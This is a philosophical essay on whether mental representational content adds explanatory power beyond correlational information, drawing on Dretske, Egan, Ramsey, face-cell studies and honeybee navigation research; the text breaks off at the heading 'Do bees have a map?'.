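# Does Representational Content Explain More Than Correlation? The Case of Bee Navigation

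## What is the difference between carrying information and having content?

In cognitive science and neuroscience, a representation is a physical state inside an animal or machine that is about something else, usually something in the surrounding world. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is at a particular place, and neuroscientists say that the firing represents that place. Biologists treat the honeybee's dance in the hive as a representation of where nectar lies, and researchers describe the internal activity of trained neural networks in much the same way. A sceptic can reply that these states merely correlate with things, and that calling them representations explains nothing more. Whether the sceptic is right depends on what content adds to correlation.

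The *vehicle* is the physical state, such as a pattern of neural firing or ink on paper. Its *content* is the condition under which the state is correct or, if the state works as an instruction, satisfied. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content is false of the world at that moment. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) uses the example of a rat to show what is odd about this. If the firing in its hippocampus misrepresents where it is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses its food. Yet whether the firing is correct depends on facts outside the rat, and those facts seem to make no difference to how one group of its neurons activates the next.

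Some of the conditions a state might be about are *proximal*, meaning they lie at the senses or the muscles, like a pattern of light on the retina. Others are *distal* and lie further out, like the flower that reflects the light. The content scientists ascribe to a state is very often distal.

### One hundred moments

Correlational information is a much cheaper commodity than content. A state R carries correlational information about a condition C when the probability of C given R differs from the probability of C overall:

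P(C|R) ≠ P(C)

This is, in simpler notation, Shea's definition. R may raise the probability or lower it, and neither R nor C need cause the other.

In an invented case, someone watches an insect at 100 moments and notes each time whether an inner state R occurs and whether nectar is present.

| | Nectar | No nectar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R occurs | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| R does not occur | 12 | 78 | 90 |
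| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Nectar is present in 20 of 100 moments, so its overall probability is 0.2. It is present in eight of the ten moments with R, so its probability given R is 0.8. R therefore carries correlational information about nectar, because it raises nectar's probability. The 0.8 alone would not have been enough, since frequent co-occurrence differs from probability-raising, as Stegmann points out in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*. If nectar had been present in 80 of the 100 moments, and still in eight of the ten with R, R would not have raised its probability.

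*Mutual information* measures how much the two columns and the two rows have to do with each other on average. It comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, and its unit is the bit, the amount that one toss of a fair coin settles. For each cell of the table, one divides the probability of the combination by the probability it would have if R and nectar were independent, takes the logarithm to base 2, and weights the result by how often the combination occurs:

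I(R;C) = Σ P(r,c) · log₂ [ P(r,c) / (P(r) · P(c)) ]

Here the four terms are 0.08 × log₂ 4, 0.02 × log₂ 0.25, 0.12 × log₂ 0.67 and 0.78 × log₂ 1.08. Their sum is 0.16 − 0.04 − 0.07 + 0.09, or about 0.14 bits. The uncertainty about nectar was initially 0.72 bits, so knowing whether R has occurred removes roughly a fifth of it.

Two of R's ten occurrences came without nectar. In the statistics these are ordinary entries. They hold P(nectar|R) down to 0.8 and contribute one term to the sum, just as the other 98 moments contribute theirs, and nothing marks them as mistakes. They count as errors only if R has the content that nectar is present, for then R occurred twice while its content was false. (Even then, the 12 moments with nectar but no R are not misrepresentations, unless the absence of R has a content of its own, such as that there is no nectar.)

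The number of errors in the same hundred moments depends on R's content, even though every cell of the table stays the same. Suppose scent reached the insect's antennae in all ten of the moments when R occurred. If R's content is that scent is present, R was never wrong. If its content is that there is enough nectar to be worth a trip, and only three of the eight flowers held that much, R was wrong seven times.

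Treating the information as probabilistic does not explain how R can be in error. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini, whose theory Stegmann discusses, hold that a signal of this kind carries the information that nectar is *probably* present. That remains true in the two moments without nectar.

Correlational information is also symmetrical. R occurs in 10 of the 100 moments overall but in 8 of the 20 with nectar, so nectar raises the probability of R from 0.1 to 0.4. The nectar therefore carries information about the insect's inner state, but nobody supposes that it represents that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* raises the same difficulty for older theories that tried to explain representation by resemblance, which is symmetrical too.

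A correlation helps an animal only if it carries over from old cases to new ones, which requires that it hold for a reason. Shea imagines a shade of green that indicates a harmful bacterium when it appears on meat. Someone who has fallen ill from such meat also avoids leaves of that shade, which happens to correlate with a toxin in leaves. The person is right about the leaves by luck, because the reason for the correlation in meat does not extend to plants.

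### Dretske's theory

The attempt to build content out of information begins with *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), by the American philosopher Fred Dretske. He wanted to explain the mind starting from something that doesn't depend on minds. Communication theory measures *how much* information passes between a source and a receiver, but Dretske wanted to know *what* information a particular signal carries. This can't be averaged, although one can average the amounts of information in, for example, the news that a grandmother has had a stroke and the news that a daughter is getting married.

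Dretske's answer, restated in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), is very strict. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. The dependence must also be lawful, so coincidences do not count. By this standard, R does not carry the information that nectar is present, because a probability of 0.8 is less than 1.

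Dretske had reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that a thing is F (probability 0.91) and the information that it is G (also 0.91) without carrying the information that it is both, because the joint probability may be lower than 0.9. Information could also be lost along a chain of copies even though each copy passed it on. Dretske also tied information to knowledge, and a person who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

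Most of Dretske's successors have thought his threshold too high, since one event rarely if ever makes another certain and animals do seem to learn from looser associations. Dretske defended it by arguing that any talk of information holds some background conditions fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, for example, but an engineer who calls the instrument reliable sets that possibility aside. Suppes (1983), in *Probability and information*, objected that scientists since the eighteenth century have accepted that unsystematic errors of observation will persist whatever they do. This is a fair objection to the threshold, but it doesn't explain how R could misrepresent. An astronomer who estimates the error in a reading has already settled what the reading measures, and what R represents is still in question.

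Under the strict definition, false information is not information, just as a decoy duck is not a duck. Dretske welcomed this consequence. But beliefs can be false, so a belief's content cannot simply be the information it carries when it occurs. Dretske therefore needed a further step.

Dretske also had to explain how a signal that carries many pieces of information can have just one of them as its content. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. He called such information *nested*. Part of his solution was to distinguish two ways of carrying a fact. In his example, a photograph of a cup of coffee cannot convey that there is coffee in the cup without also conveying roughly how much there is and what shape the cup has, whereas the spoken sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys only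 that there is coffee in the cup. On this theory, forming a concept means learning to discard the extra information, so that many different sights of birds all produce a single type of inner state.

Dretske used learning to explain how beliefs can be false. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, correcting the child's mistakes, until a type of state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. Later the child sees an airplane and says "bird". Dretske argued that the child misrepresents the airplane as a bird, because it has triggered a state of a type that developed to carry information about birds. The type gets its content from the training, so a particular state of that type can have this content even when something that isn't a bird triggers it.

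Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, report wide agreement that the old difficulties return inside the learning period. If an airplane had flown past during the lessons, the child might well have said "bird" then too, so why isn't the content *bird or airplane*? If the answer is that the teacher would have corrected the child, then the correction and its purpose fix the content, not the flow of information alone. Dretske himself, who later turned to how content could cause behaviour, came to identify a state's content with what it has the *function* of indicating.

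### The strongest correlation

Every state correlates with many conditions, and the one it correlates with most strongly is usually not the one it represents. So even if certainty is too strict a requirement for content, strongest correlation is a poor replacement for it.

If scent reached the insect's antennae in eleven moments, the ten when R occurred and one other, then R raises the probability of scent from 0.11 to 1. The mutual information between them is about 0.42 bits, three times the figure for nectar. This is normal because the world affects an animal's inner states through its senses, and some reliability is lost at each stage. Shea notes that a neural state usually correlates best with other neural states, its own immediate causes and effects. Similarly, a person's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that they have been thinking about food than that there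 is any milk.

Disjunctions make matters worse, because adding an alternative can never lower a probability. If R makes nectar 0.8 probable, it makes "nectar or a drained flower" at least 0.8 probable. Suppose the insect faced a drained flower both times R occurred without nectar, and in three moments with neither R nor nectar. The disjunctive condition then held in 25 moments, R raises its probability from 0.25 to 1, and the mutual information is 0.23 bits, again higher than for nectar alone. On this reckoning R never misrepresents, because each apparent error counts as one more thing that R is about. Jerry Fodor made this famous as the *disjunction problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who mistakes a fox for a dog. The same reasoning would make the thought about a dog or a fox, and therefore true.

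One more careful version of the idea is Marius Usher's, from 2001. On his account, R represents C if C makes R more probable than any other condition does, and R makes C more probable than any other inner state does. Neither probability has to be 1, so the account allows occasional errors, but Artiga and Sebastián argue that it cannot allow frequent ones. Their example is the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each trigger a predator's avoidance state 60 per cent of the time. Then bees do not make that state more probable than droneflies do, so it fails Usher's first requirement for representing bees. If bees evolve to look a little less like droneflies, droneflies will make the state more probable than bees do. The state would then represent droneflies, and it would be a mystery why the predator avoids harmless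 food.

They add that, on such theories, killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state. This seems less damaging to Usher, because Usher's first comparison is about how often each kind of insect triggers the state, not how many of each there are. The case of the evolving bees doesn't depend on these numbers.

The theory also still tends to identify proximal conditions as what a state represents. Neuroscientists usually take the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, to represent faces. But its activity probably tracks earlier activity in the visual system more closely than it tracks faces, so the theory implies that it represents that earlier activity. Chris Eliasmith, who defends a similar theory, proposes to exclude anything connected to the state by an internal computation. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still allows external rivals, such as things that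 merely look like faces, and wrongly rules out cases where brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

An inner state can have as its content something it correlates with only weakly. An animal may do well to flee at a sign that makes a predator only slightly more likely, because fleeing needlessly does it little harm, while staying near a predator could kill it. If the sign raises the chance of a predator from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, an inner state with the content that a predator is near will be false 19 times out of 20. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, includes weak signs of predators among the cases where the more strongly correlated condition is less plausible as the content.

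The strength of a correlation can still be evidence of content. Neuroscientists look for neurons whose firing correlates strongly with some feature of a stimulus, and they treat the correlation as a clue to what the brain represents. Shea thinks this is reasonable, because a strong correlation is often a sign of what a system has evolved or learned to track. But then the evolution or learning, rather than the strength itself, makes the correlation a guide to content.

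### Three questions about representation

Arguments about representation often conflate two separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes the representational status question, which asks what makes a state a representation at all, from the content-determination question, which asks why a representation has the particular content it has. Correlation alone answers neither question well. Anything with causes and effects carries information about them, so footprints and tree rings would count as representations. Correlation also leaves too many candidates for a representation's content. Philosophers disagree about how far to separate the two questions. William Ramsey separates them, while Shea offers a single account that answers both.

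The remaining question, and the one at issue in the bee case, is what citing content explains. Shea (2013) asks what we would add to a complete wiring diagram, which describes how stimulation of an animal's senses leads through a series of inner states to its bodily movements, by labelling some of those states with contents. A theory could establish that R is a representation, and that its content is nectar rather than scent, without answering this question, because the diagram already accounts for each movement without mentioning nectar.

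## Why might content add nothing to the explanation?

The sceptic's objection can take the form of a short argument.

1. What an inner state does next depends on its own physical properties, on the states around it and on the stimulation that arrives from outside.
2. A complete wiring diagram therefore explains every movement the animal makes, and it mentions no contents.
3. Some facts about behaviour go beyond movement, such as the fact that a certain movement usually gets the animal food. Correlations between the vehicles and the world explain these, perhaps together with a history of selection or learning, and again nobody has to mention contents.
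4. Content explains something only if leaving it out makes an explanation worse.
5. So content explains nothing.

Critics of content disagree about how much the third step needs to include. Suppose R makes the invented insect extend its tongue. The simplest explanation describes only the *vehicles*, with R exciting certain neurons that contract certain muscles. A fuller one adds *correlations*. Nectar is likely to be present when R occurs, so an insect that extends its tongue then usually gets nectar. The fullest adds *functions*, explaining that insects have this wiring because it helped their ancestors feed. None of the three includes the claim that R represents nectar.

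The philosopher Stephen Stich and the linguist Noam Chomsky explain behavior using only the vehicles, the internal states said to carry content. The philosopher Frances Egan also includes the correlations, and the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin add the functions as well. An answer to one of these critics may therefore not work against the others. If a defender of content shows that nobody can explain how the insect gets its meals without mentioning nectar, that counts against Stich and Chomsky, but Egan already mentions nectar. If the defender shows that correlations cannot separate a mistake from any other event, that may count against Egan, but not against Hutto and Myin, who can describe a mistake as a state failing to perform its function.

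The case for explaining cognition by representational vehicles alone, without their content, grew out of the idea that thinking is computation. In *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, Knoll (2015) recounts that Jerry Fodor insisted there could be no computation without representation, yet the computations depended only on the form of the symbols, not their meaning. Changing what each symbol represented would therefore not change how the machine ran. Chomsky took a similar view of vision. He denied that there was any meaningful question about the content of a frog's "representation of" a fly, and he regarded such talk as informal presentation, not part of the theory.

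Knoll thinks the objection is right about only some processes. Early perception works largely in isolation from whatever else the animal knows, and he argues that scientists can explain it as computation without content. But other processes can be revised in light of any information at all, and he thinks scientists need content to settle which of their states count as the same.

### Egan's case

Egan has developed the objection furthest, most fully in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), she reduces it to three claims: no special relation holds between a mental state and what it is about; the same kind of state could have had a different content or none; and people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

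One of her main examples is the first stage of David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. A filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and blurs it with a Gaussian, or bell curve, to remove noise. It then applies the Laplacian, a kind of second derivative, to work out how the intensity changes across the image. For example, ignoring the blurring, a row of six points with intensities 1, 1, 3, 7, 9 and 9 has steps of 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 between neighbours. The differences between successive steps are 2, 2, −2 and −2. The sign changes at the steepest step, from 3 to 7, where the edge of an object is likely to be.

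Nothing in this arithmetic concerns edges, or even light. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan points out that the same device could smooth inputs in an auditory system, and that it would still compute the same function if light behaved differently. Its inputs and outputs stand for the numbers that go into the function and come out of it, which she calls *mathematical content*. She uses *cognitive content* for what people usually mean by content, for example that there is an edge over there.

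On Egan's account, a theory of a cognitive capacity consists of a mathematical function, the algorithm and mechanism that compute it, and an *ecological component*, which covers general facts about the animal's normal surroundings, including robust correlations between its inner structures and distal conditions. For example, sharp changes in intensity usually coincide with physical boundaries, so computing Marr's function helps a creature see what is where. Egan holds that these facts are enough to explain the creature's success. The statement that one of the creature's inner structures represents an edge is a *gloss*, an informal description that connects the theory with what people wanted it to explain.

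Egan holds that cognitive content belongs to the theory itself only if scientists sort inner states into kinds partly by their content and some privileged natural relation determines what that content is.

Egan argues against the idea that scientists sort states by content. She imagines a mechanism called Visua, whose states covary with edges. It has a physical duplicate on a planet where light behaves so differently that the same states covary with shadows instead, and tracking shadows there helps an animal to see what is where. Both run the same algorithm on the same hardware, so she counts them as one mechanism, though theorists on the two planets would assign its states different contents. A publisher asks for a textbook that will sell on both planets. Its author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall because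 readers now need an appendix to learn how the theory applies to their own vision. "Edgedow" is no less scientifically respectable than "edge", and Egan concludes that the choice between them depends on the audience.

Egan uses the frog to argue that no natural relation fixes content. In the frog's normal surroundings, flies, food and small dark moving things all correlate with the state that makes it snap. In an exchange with a reader of her précis, Egan wrote that a theorist might choose *fly* to explain the frog's role in its environment, *food* to explain its survival, and *small dark moving thing* to explain how the mechanism works. The reader objected that theorists who set out to explain a capacity such as catching prey have already described it in terms of what it is about. Egan agreed, but replied that it doesn't follow that their explanation has to be in those terms. That seems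 right, because an explanation of how an animal represents its surroundings would be circular if it assumed that some part of the animal represents them.

The gloss is still useful for describing errors. In dim light, a shadow may trigger the state that edges normally trigger. The filter computes what it always computes, but here that isn't enough for seeing what is where. Egan is willing to call this a misrepresentation, but only relative to the task the theorist set out to explain.

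In *Content is pragmatic* (2020), her comments on Shea's book, Egan grants that a full explanation of an animal's success must cite the correlation between its inner states and the world. She denies that calling this correlation representation adds anything essential. She says the same of Shea's whole set of conditions, which includes functions that selection or learning has stabilised, so she could fall back on functions if correlations turned out to be too little. (Shea's answer is that a critic who accepts all these conditions is only disputing a word.)

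Nico Orlandi thinks the Visua style of argument begs the question. In *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation* (2026), Orlandi doubts that a filter in the eye and a filter in the ear would have states of the same kind merely because they compute the same function. An aneroid barometer, after all, can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, depending on what it measures. Orlandi adds that if nobody can specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it doesn't follow that they represent nothing, or whatever suits the theorist. These are fair points, but they show only that content may be real, and neither includes an example of an explanation that gets worse without it.

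A more awkward problem concerns the mathematics that Egan keeps. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, describes an electronic gate whose output depends on two input voltages:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
| low | low | low |

The gate's output is high if either input is high, and low only if both are low. It therefore computes OR if high means true, and AND if low means true. Shagrir connects the gate to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. OR explains how the arm moves if high voltages represent pressure, and AND explains it if low voltages do. So which function the gate computes seems to depend on what the voltages represent. If so, the mathematics is either partly about the world or itself a gloss.

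Egan could reply that a description of the sensors already includes which voltage goes with pressure, and that this is just another correlation. Shagrir notes that some philosophers appeal to wiring or surroundings here. But Egan's claim that an inner structure has its mathematical content essentially becomes harder to maintain, since the same gate can be given either function.

In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Caitlin Mace and Adina Roskies argue from laboratory practice that content is too central to the search for vehicles to lie outside the theory. To find a vehicle, experimenters look for neural signals that correlate with something they provisionally take the brain to represent. As they refine that hypothesis, they may also change their minds about the vehicle, for instance by looking at the timing of a cell's spikes rather than their rate. But Mace and Roskies allow that a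 complete theory might be able to do without content. This seems to concede Egan's main point, since scientists may need a hypothesis about content to find an explanation that doesn't include it.

### Firing pins and frogs

William Ramsey's complaint is about which states deserve to count as representations at all. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) he poses what he calls the job description challenge: anyone who calls a state a representation must say what it does that makes it one. In his view, it isn't enough for a state to occur when some condition holds and then set off a response. When someone pulls the trigger of a rifle, the firing pin strikes the cartridge and the rifle goes off. The pin's movement correlates very well with the pull of the trigger, but nobody explains the shot by saying that the pin represents the pull. It is a relay, and Ramsey thinks that many supposed representations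 in neuroscience, such as cells that detect a particular feature, are relays as well. (He does not think this of inner maps.)

The firing pin even has a function, because a gunsmith put it there to pass on the pull of the trigger. If correlation and function were enough for content, the firing pin would have content.

Hutto and Myin accept that an animal's inner states covary with conditions outside it, guide its behaviour, and exist because such states did so in the past. They think this is not enough for content, because a state with content must present things as being a certain way. As Mann and Pain (2021) set out the argument in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, such a state must be capable of being true or false. It must also represent its object under one description and not another, as a person can think of Venus as the morning star without thinking of it as the evening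 star.

Hutto and Myin deny that natural selection can supply such a description. If frogs survived because they caught flies, and the flies were food, then the frogs also survived because they caught food, and nothing in their history favours one description over the other. Hutto and Myin prefer a version of teleosemantics without content, which lets them treat the frog's state as directed at flies, and as having a function it can fail to perform, without calling it true or false.

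Mann and Pain agree that covariation is not content, but they reply that teleosemantics, at least in Ruth Millikan's version, appeals to more than covariation. When a sender and a receiver have evolved together, the receiver's response suits a particular state of affairs, and the sender's function is to produce signals that correspond to it. That state of affairs is the signal's truth condition. Unlike a correlation, this correspondence can hold or fail for a single signal, whatever usually happens. If the frog's visual system misfires just as a fly passes, its signal is true by accident. Mann and Pain deny that a theory of content has to meet the second requirement.

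This is a good reply to the charge that functions cannot provide truth and falsity, but it leaves open whether truth and falsity explain anything. All parties agree that the frog has an evolved connection between eye and tongue, and they agree on why it gets nothing to eat when it snaps at a shadow. Mann and Pain themselves worry that the disagreement over truth may be purely verbal. Millikan's account also may not exclude the firing pin, since a gunsmith designed the trigger and the firing chamber to work together through it.

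### Cells that respond to faces

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, accepts both of Egan's requirements and argues that a well-known experiment by Le Chang and Doris Tsao meets them. In *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017), Chang and Tsao studied how single cells in macaque brains respond to faces.

Chang and Tsao began with 200 faces from an online database and marked landmarks on each by hand. They then used principal components analysis to find the combinations of measurements on which the faces differed most. The first component of shape, for example, combined changes in the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. They used 25 dimensions for shape and 25 for appearance, which includes the texture and colour of the skin, so 50 numbers described each face. Software generated new faces by choosing the numbers at random.

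For each cell, they worked out the average stimulus to which it responded. This gave the cell's *axis*, another list of 50 numbers, which measures how strongly each dimension drives it. On average a cell encoded 6.1 of the dimensions. Its response to a face was roughly the *dot product* of the two lists:

response = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₅₀x₅₀

Here the a's are the cell's axis and the x's describe the face. With just one dimension of shape and one of appearance, a face might score 3 for shape and 1 for appearance. A cell with the axis (1, 0) would respond with 3, and a cell with the axis (0, 1) would respond with 1.

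Most cells in the middle lateral and middle fundus patches, two neighbouring regions, responded mainly to shape, while most in the anterior medial patch responded mainly to appearance. Each area also contained some cells of the other type. Chang and Tsao could use the recordings to reconstruct the faces the monkeys had seen, with high accuracy, and they concluded that about 200 cells were enough to decode any human face.

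Heemskerk argues that the two types of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so only their content, shape in one case and appearance in the other, can distinguish them. Egan can easily reply that taking the dot product with (1, 0) is a different function from taking it with (0, 1), just as doubling a number differs from tripling it. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and points out that no mathematical principle determines the numbers in a cell's axis. They come from how the cell responds to features of real images, and without those features nobody could explain how the monkey recognises a face. He is right, but how a cell responds to features of images is a fact about covariation, and Egan's ecological component can already include such facts.

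Heemskerk also has to show that changing the content would change the system. He imagines that faces become as flat as a mannequin's but each gives off its own sound, and that the shape cells come to carry information about sound. The animal then either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a new strategy. But the cells' inputs have also changed, along with what other cells must do with them, so someone who cited only vehicles and correlations would predict the same result. Visua and its duplicate are a better test because they are internally identical. Heemskerk would apparently still count them as different systems, because he requires only that scientists would have to revise their hypothesis about how the task gets done. Egan can agree that scientists would have to revise it, but say that they are revising the ecological component.

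He does better on Egan's second requirement. Faces covary with hands, but hands play no part in recognising faces, so Heemskerk needs a stricter relation than covariation. He proposes to restrict content to what the system can take in through its senses and what later stages of processing can recover. He imagines a neuron that fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, feeding into cells that treat anything above 50 as 50. An experimenter could tell the two colours apart from the neuron's activity, but the brain could not, so on his view the difference between them is no part of the content. This limit has nothing to do with the theorist's interests or the intended readers. It would also remove some of Egan's freedom in the case of the frog. If all the animal's brain can recover is that something small and dark is moving, then *food* is not among the candidates. (The price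 is that a frog which snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything.)

Chang and Tsao mostly showed what they themselves could decode from the cells. Their hypothesis that macaque brains use the information in this way needs more testing, as Heemskerk acknowledges. If it is true, one can explain how the monkey recognises a face by describing which features drive each cell and what later cells recover from its activity. These are encoding and decoding relations, and on Heemskerk's own definition encoding requires only a mathematical function that maps values of one thing to values of another. No step of the explanation depends on whether any cell's activity is correct or incorrect. The experiment therefore supports an explanation in terms of vehicles and the correlations that the brain can use. To show that content contributes to the explanation, one would need a fact about the monkey's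 behaviour that depends on whether a state is true or false.

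## How do honeybees find food and direct each other to it?

Honeybees are a good test case for whether representational content explains more than correlation. A forager that has found nectar dances on the comb in the dark hive, and some of the bees that follow the dance then fly to a spot hundreds of metres away where they have never been. Experimenters can interfere with nearly every stage of this process and make both dancers and followers err in ways the experimenters predicted.

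### The waggle dance

The dance traces a figure of eight. The bee runs forward in a straight line while waggling its abdomen from side to side, loops back to the start on one side, runs forward again, and loops back on the other. The angle and the duration of the straight run both vary with the position of the food. (Biologists say that the run encodes this position. Whether it has content is a further question.)

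The comb hangs vertically, and the angle between the run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, measured from the hive. Suppose food lies 300 metres from a hive in Europe, at a compass bearing of 60°. When the sun is in the south-east, at 135°, the food is 75° to the left of it, so the forager's run points 75° to the left of vertical. Once the sun has moved to the south, at 180°, the run for the same food points 120° to the left.

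The run also lasts longer when the food is further away. Srinivasan and colleagues (2000), in *Honeybee Navigation*, filmed bees that had visited feeders between 60 and 350 metres from their hives on a university campus in Australia. The average durations lay almost exactly on a straight line:

duration in milliseconds = 95.91 + 1.88 × distance in metres

On that campus, a bee returning from food 300 metres away would make a run of about 660 milliseconds on average. Individual bees varied considerably: at 350 metres, the standard deviation between bees was 129 milliseconds, about as much as an extra 70 metres would add. For food within about 50 metres, bees of this kind mostly perform *round dances* instead.

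### The sun compass

Bees steer by the sun, but its compass direction can change by more than 40° within an hour, as Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*. Bees correct for this with an internal daily clock and a learned *ephemeris function*, which gives the sun's position at each time of day and differs with latitude and season. A recruit, meaning a bee that has followed a dance, uses the same function to turn the angle of the dance into a compass direction. According to *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees*, bees also steer by the pattern of polarised light in the sky, which they detect with specialised receptors at the upper edge of the eye.

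A wrong clock causes a predictable error in this kind of compass. Suppose a bee sets out for the north at noon, when the sun is at 180°, but its clock is three hours slow and its ephemeris function puts the sun at 120°. The bee would keep the sun 120° to the right of its course, expecting to fly north. Because the sun is actually at 180°, it would fly on a bearing of 60° instead.

### The odometer

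Biologists used to think that bees estimate distance from the energy they spend flying. The rival theory was that bees add up *optic flow*, the movement of the world's image across their eyes. To test which was right, Srinivasan and colleagues trained bees to collect sugar solution in a wooden tunnel 6.4 metres long, 11 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high. The walls of such a narrow tunnel produce much more image motion per metre of flight than bushes and grass do outdoors.

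| Lining of the tunnel | Position of the feeder | Distance flown | Usual dance | Outdoor distance that gives the same waggle duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | At the entrance | 35 m | Round (85.2%) | – |
| Random pattern | 6 m inside | 41 m | Waggle (90.0%) | 230 m |
| Lengthwise stripes | 6 m inside | 41 m | Round (86.7%) | – |
| Random pattern, tunnel close to the hive | 6 m inside | 12 m | Waggle (87.5%) | 184 m |

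Flying six metres in the tunnel lengthened the dance about as much as flying 186 metres in open country would have, and a bee can hardly have spent that much energy on six metres. The effect disappeared when the walls had stripes running along the direction of flight, which produce almost no image motion, although the bees had flown just as far. The waggle durations come from only four bees in the 41-metre case and seven in the 12-metre case, but an error by a factor of five or more is too large to blame on a few unusual bees. *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, a 2025 review, cites several other studies with the same implication.

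The team knew the size of the tunnel, so they could calibrate the odometer in degrees. A bee that flies down the middle is 5.5 centimetres from each wall, so for each centimetre it moves forward, the image of the wall beside it shifts by 10.3°. Over six metres this adds up to 6,180°. By the formula above, 186 metres outdoors adds 350 milliseconds to the run. Each millisecond of waggling therefore corresponds to about 17.7° of image motion (6,180 ÷ 350).

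Flying faster does not change the total. If the bee flies at speed V, the image moves at k × V degrees per second, where k depends on the surroundings. A stretch of length d takes d ÷ V seconds, so the image moves by

kV × d/V = kd

The speed cancels out, but k does not, and k is larger when the surroundings are closer. Waggle duration therefore correlates with image motion both in the tunnel and outdoors, but with distance only where the surroundings are similar. Flying low also increases waggle duration. According to *Honeybee Odometry*, the dances of bees that fly close to the ground correspond to a much longer distance than the dances of other bees that have flown just as far.

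Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a recruit reaches the food by taking the same route as the dancer, and so experiencing the same image motion along the way. Dacke and Srinivasan (2007), in *Honeybee navigation*, found that bees add up image motion whichever way the image moves across the eye, so their odometer does not isolate horizontal distance. Dacke and Srinivasan think this makes it harder to understand how recruits navigate reliably.

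Si, Srinivasan and Zhang, in *Honeybee navigation*, report that the pattern's contrast and fineness have little effect on the dance, and that even sparse patterns give a strong signal. *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation* (2024) accepts the tunnel evidence but argues that what a bee has learned about landmarks can override optic flow. Image motion's contribution to the odometer is about as well established as anything in this field, but it may not be the only input.

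### Path integration

Foragers often take crooked routes, yet they can fly straight home by *path integration*, combining the direction and length of each stretch into a single vector.

Suppose a bee flies 300 metres east and then 400 metres north. It has flown 700 metres, but by Pythagoras's theorem it is 500 metres from the hive, at a bearing of about 37°. To get home, it must fly 500 metres at a bearing of about 217°. For a route with more turns, each stretch adds its length times the sine of its bearing to an eastward total, and its length times the cosine of its bearing to a northward total. A brain that kept these two running totals would have the information it needs to direct the bee home from anywhere on its route.

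The dance also depends on this computation. *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees* reports that after a detour around an obstacle, the forager's dance matches the straight line to the food rather than the distance flown. On this scheme, an odometer error can also cause an error in direction. If dense bushes doubled the image motion on the northward leg of the example, the totals would be 300 and 800, and the bearing would be 21° instead of 37°.

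To do this, a brain needs signals for heading and speed, and a way to accumulate the result. The likely site is the central complex, a region of the insect brain that acts as an internal compass. In a nocturnal species of bee, neurons in the noduli, which feed into the central complex, respond to the direction and speed of image motion. *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance* takes this as strong support for the proposal that the central complex combines heading with distance during the flight. But researchers largely don't know how the honeybee's neurons measure distance, or whether the central complex controls the movements of the dance.

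Bees can also keep such vectors for later. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found that bumblebees foraging on foot could transfer several vectors into long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place to get home.

### How far the dance takes a recruit

Karl von Frisch won a Nobel Prize for discovering that recruits use the direction and distance indicated by the dance. For decades, sceptics argued that recruits mostly follow scent. In *East Learns from West*, European honeybees danced for a feeder 500 metres south-west of the hive. The Asiatic honeybees they recruited could choose between feeders at 400, 500 and 600 metres in that direction, and significantly more visited the one at 500 metres than either of the others. Honeybees can therefore use the dance of another species.

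Biologists can use radar to track a bee's whole flight. They glue a tiny transponder to the bee's back, which returns the radar signal at twice its original frequency, making it easy to distinguish from echoes off the ground. Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) used this technique in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*. According to *Bees as Biosensors*, a review that argues biologists undervalue scent, Riley's team found that the dance brought bees near the food but seldom to the food itself. Only 2 of 19 tracked bees found the feeder. The others searched up to 200 metres from it, some for up to 20 minutes.

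These results are compatible because the dance gets a recruit to roughly the right area, where scent or the sight of flowers can guide it to the food. How much a colony relies on dances also varies. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* tracked recruitment between two identically scented feeders, using 190 marked bees from four colonies. Following dances was crucial for reaching a feeder that was new to the bee, even though it already knew the scent. Palmer, Samuelson and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging distance distributions reveal how honeybee waggle dance recruitment varies with landscape*, conclude that the role of recruitment differs between landscapes.

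### Do bees have a map?

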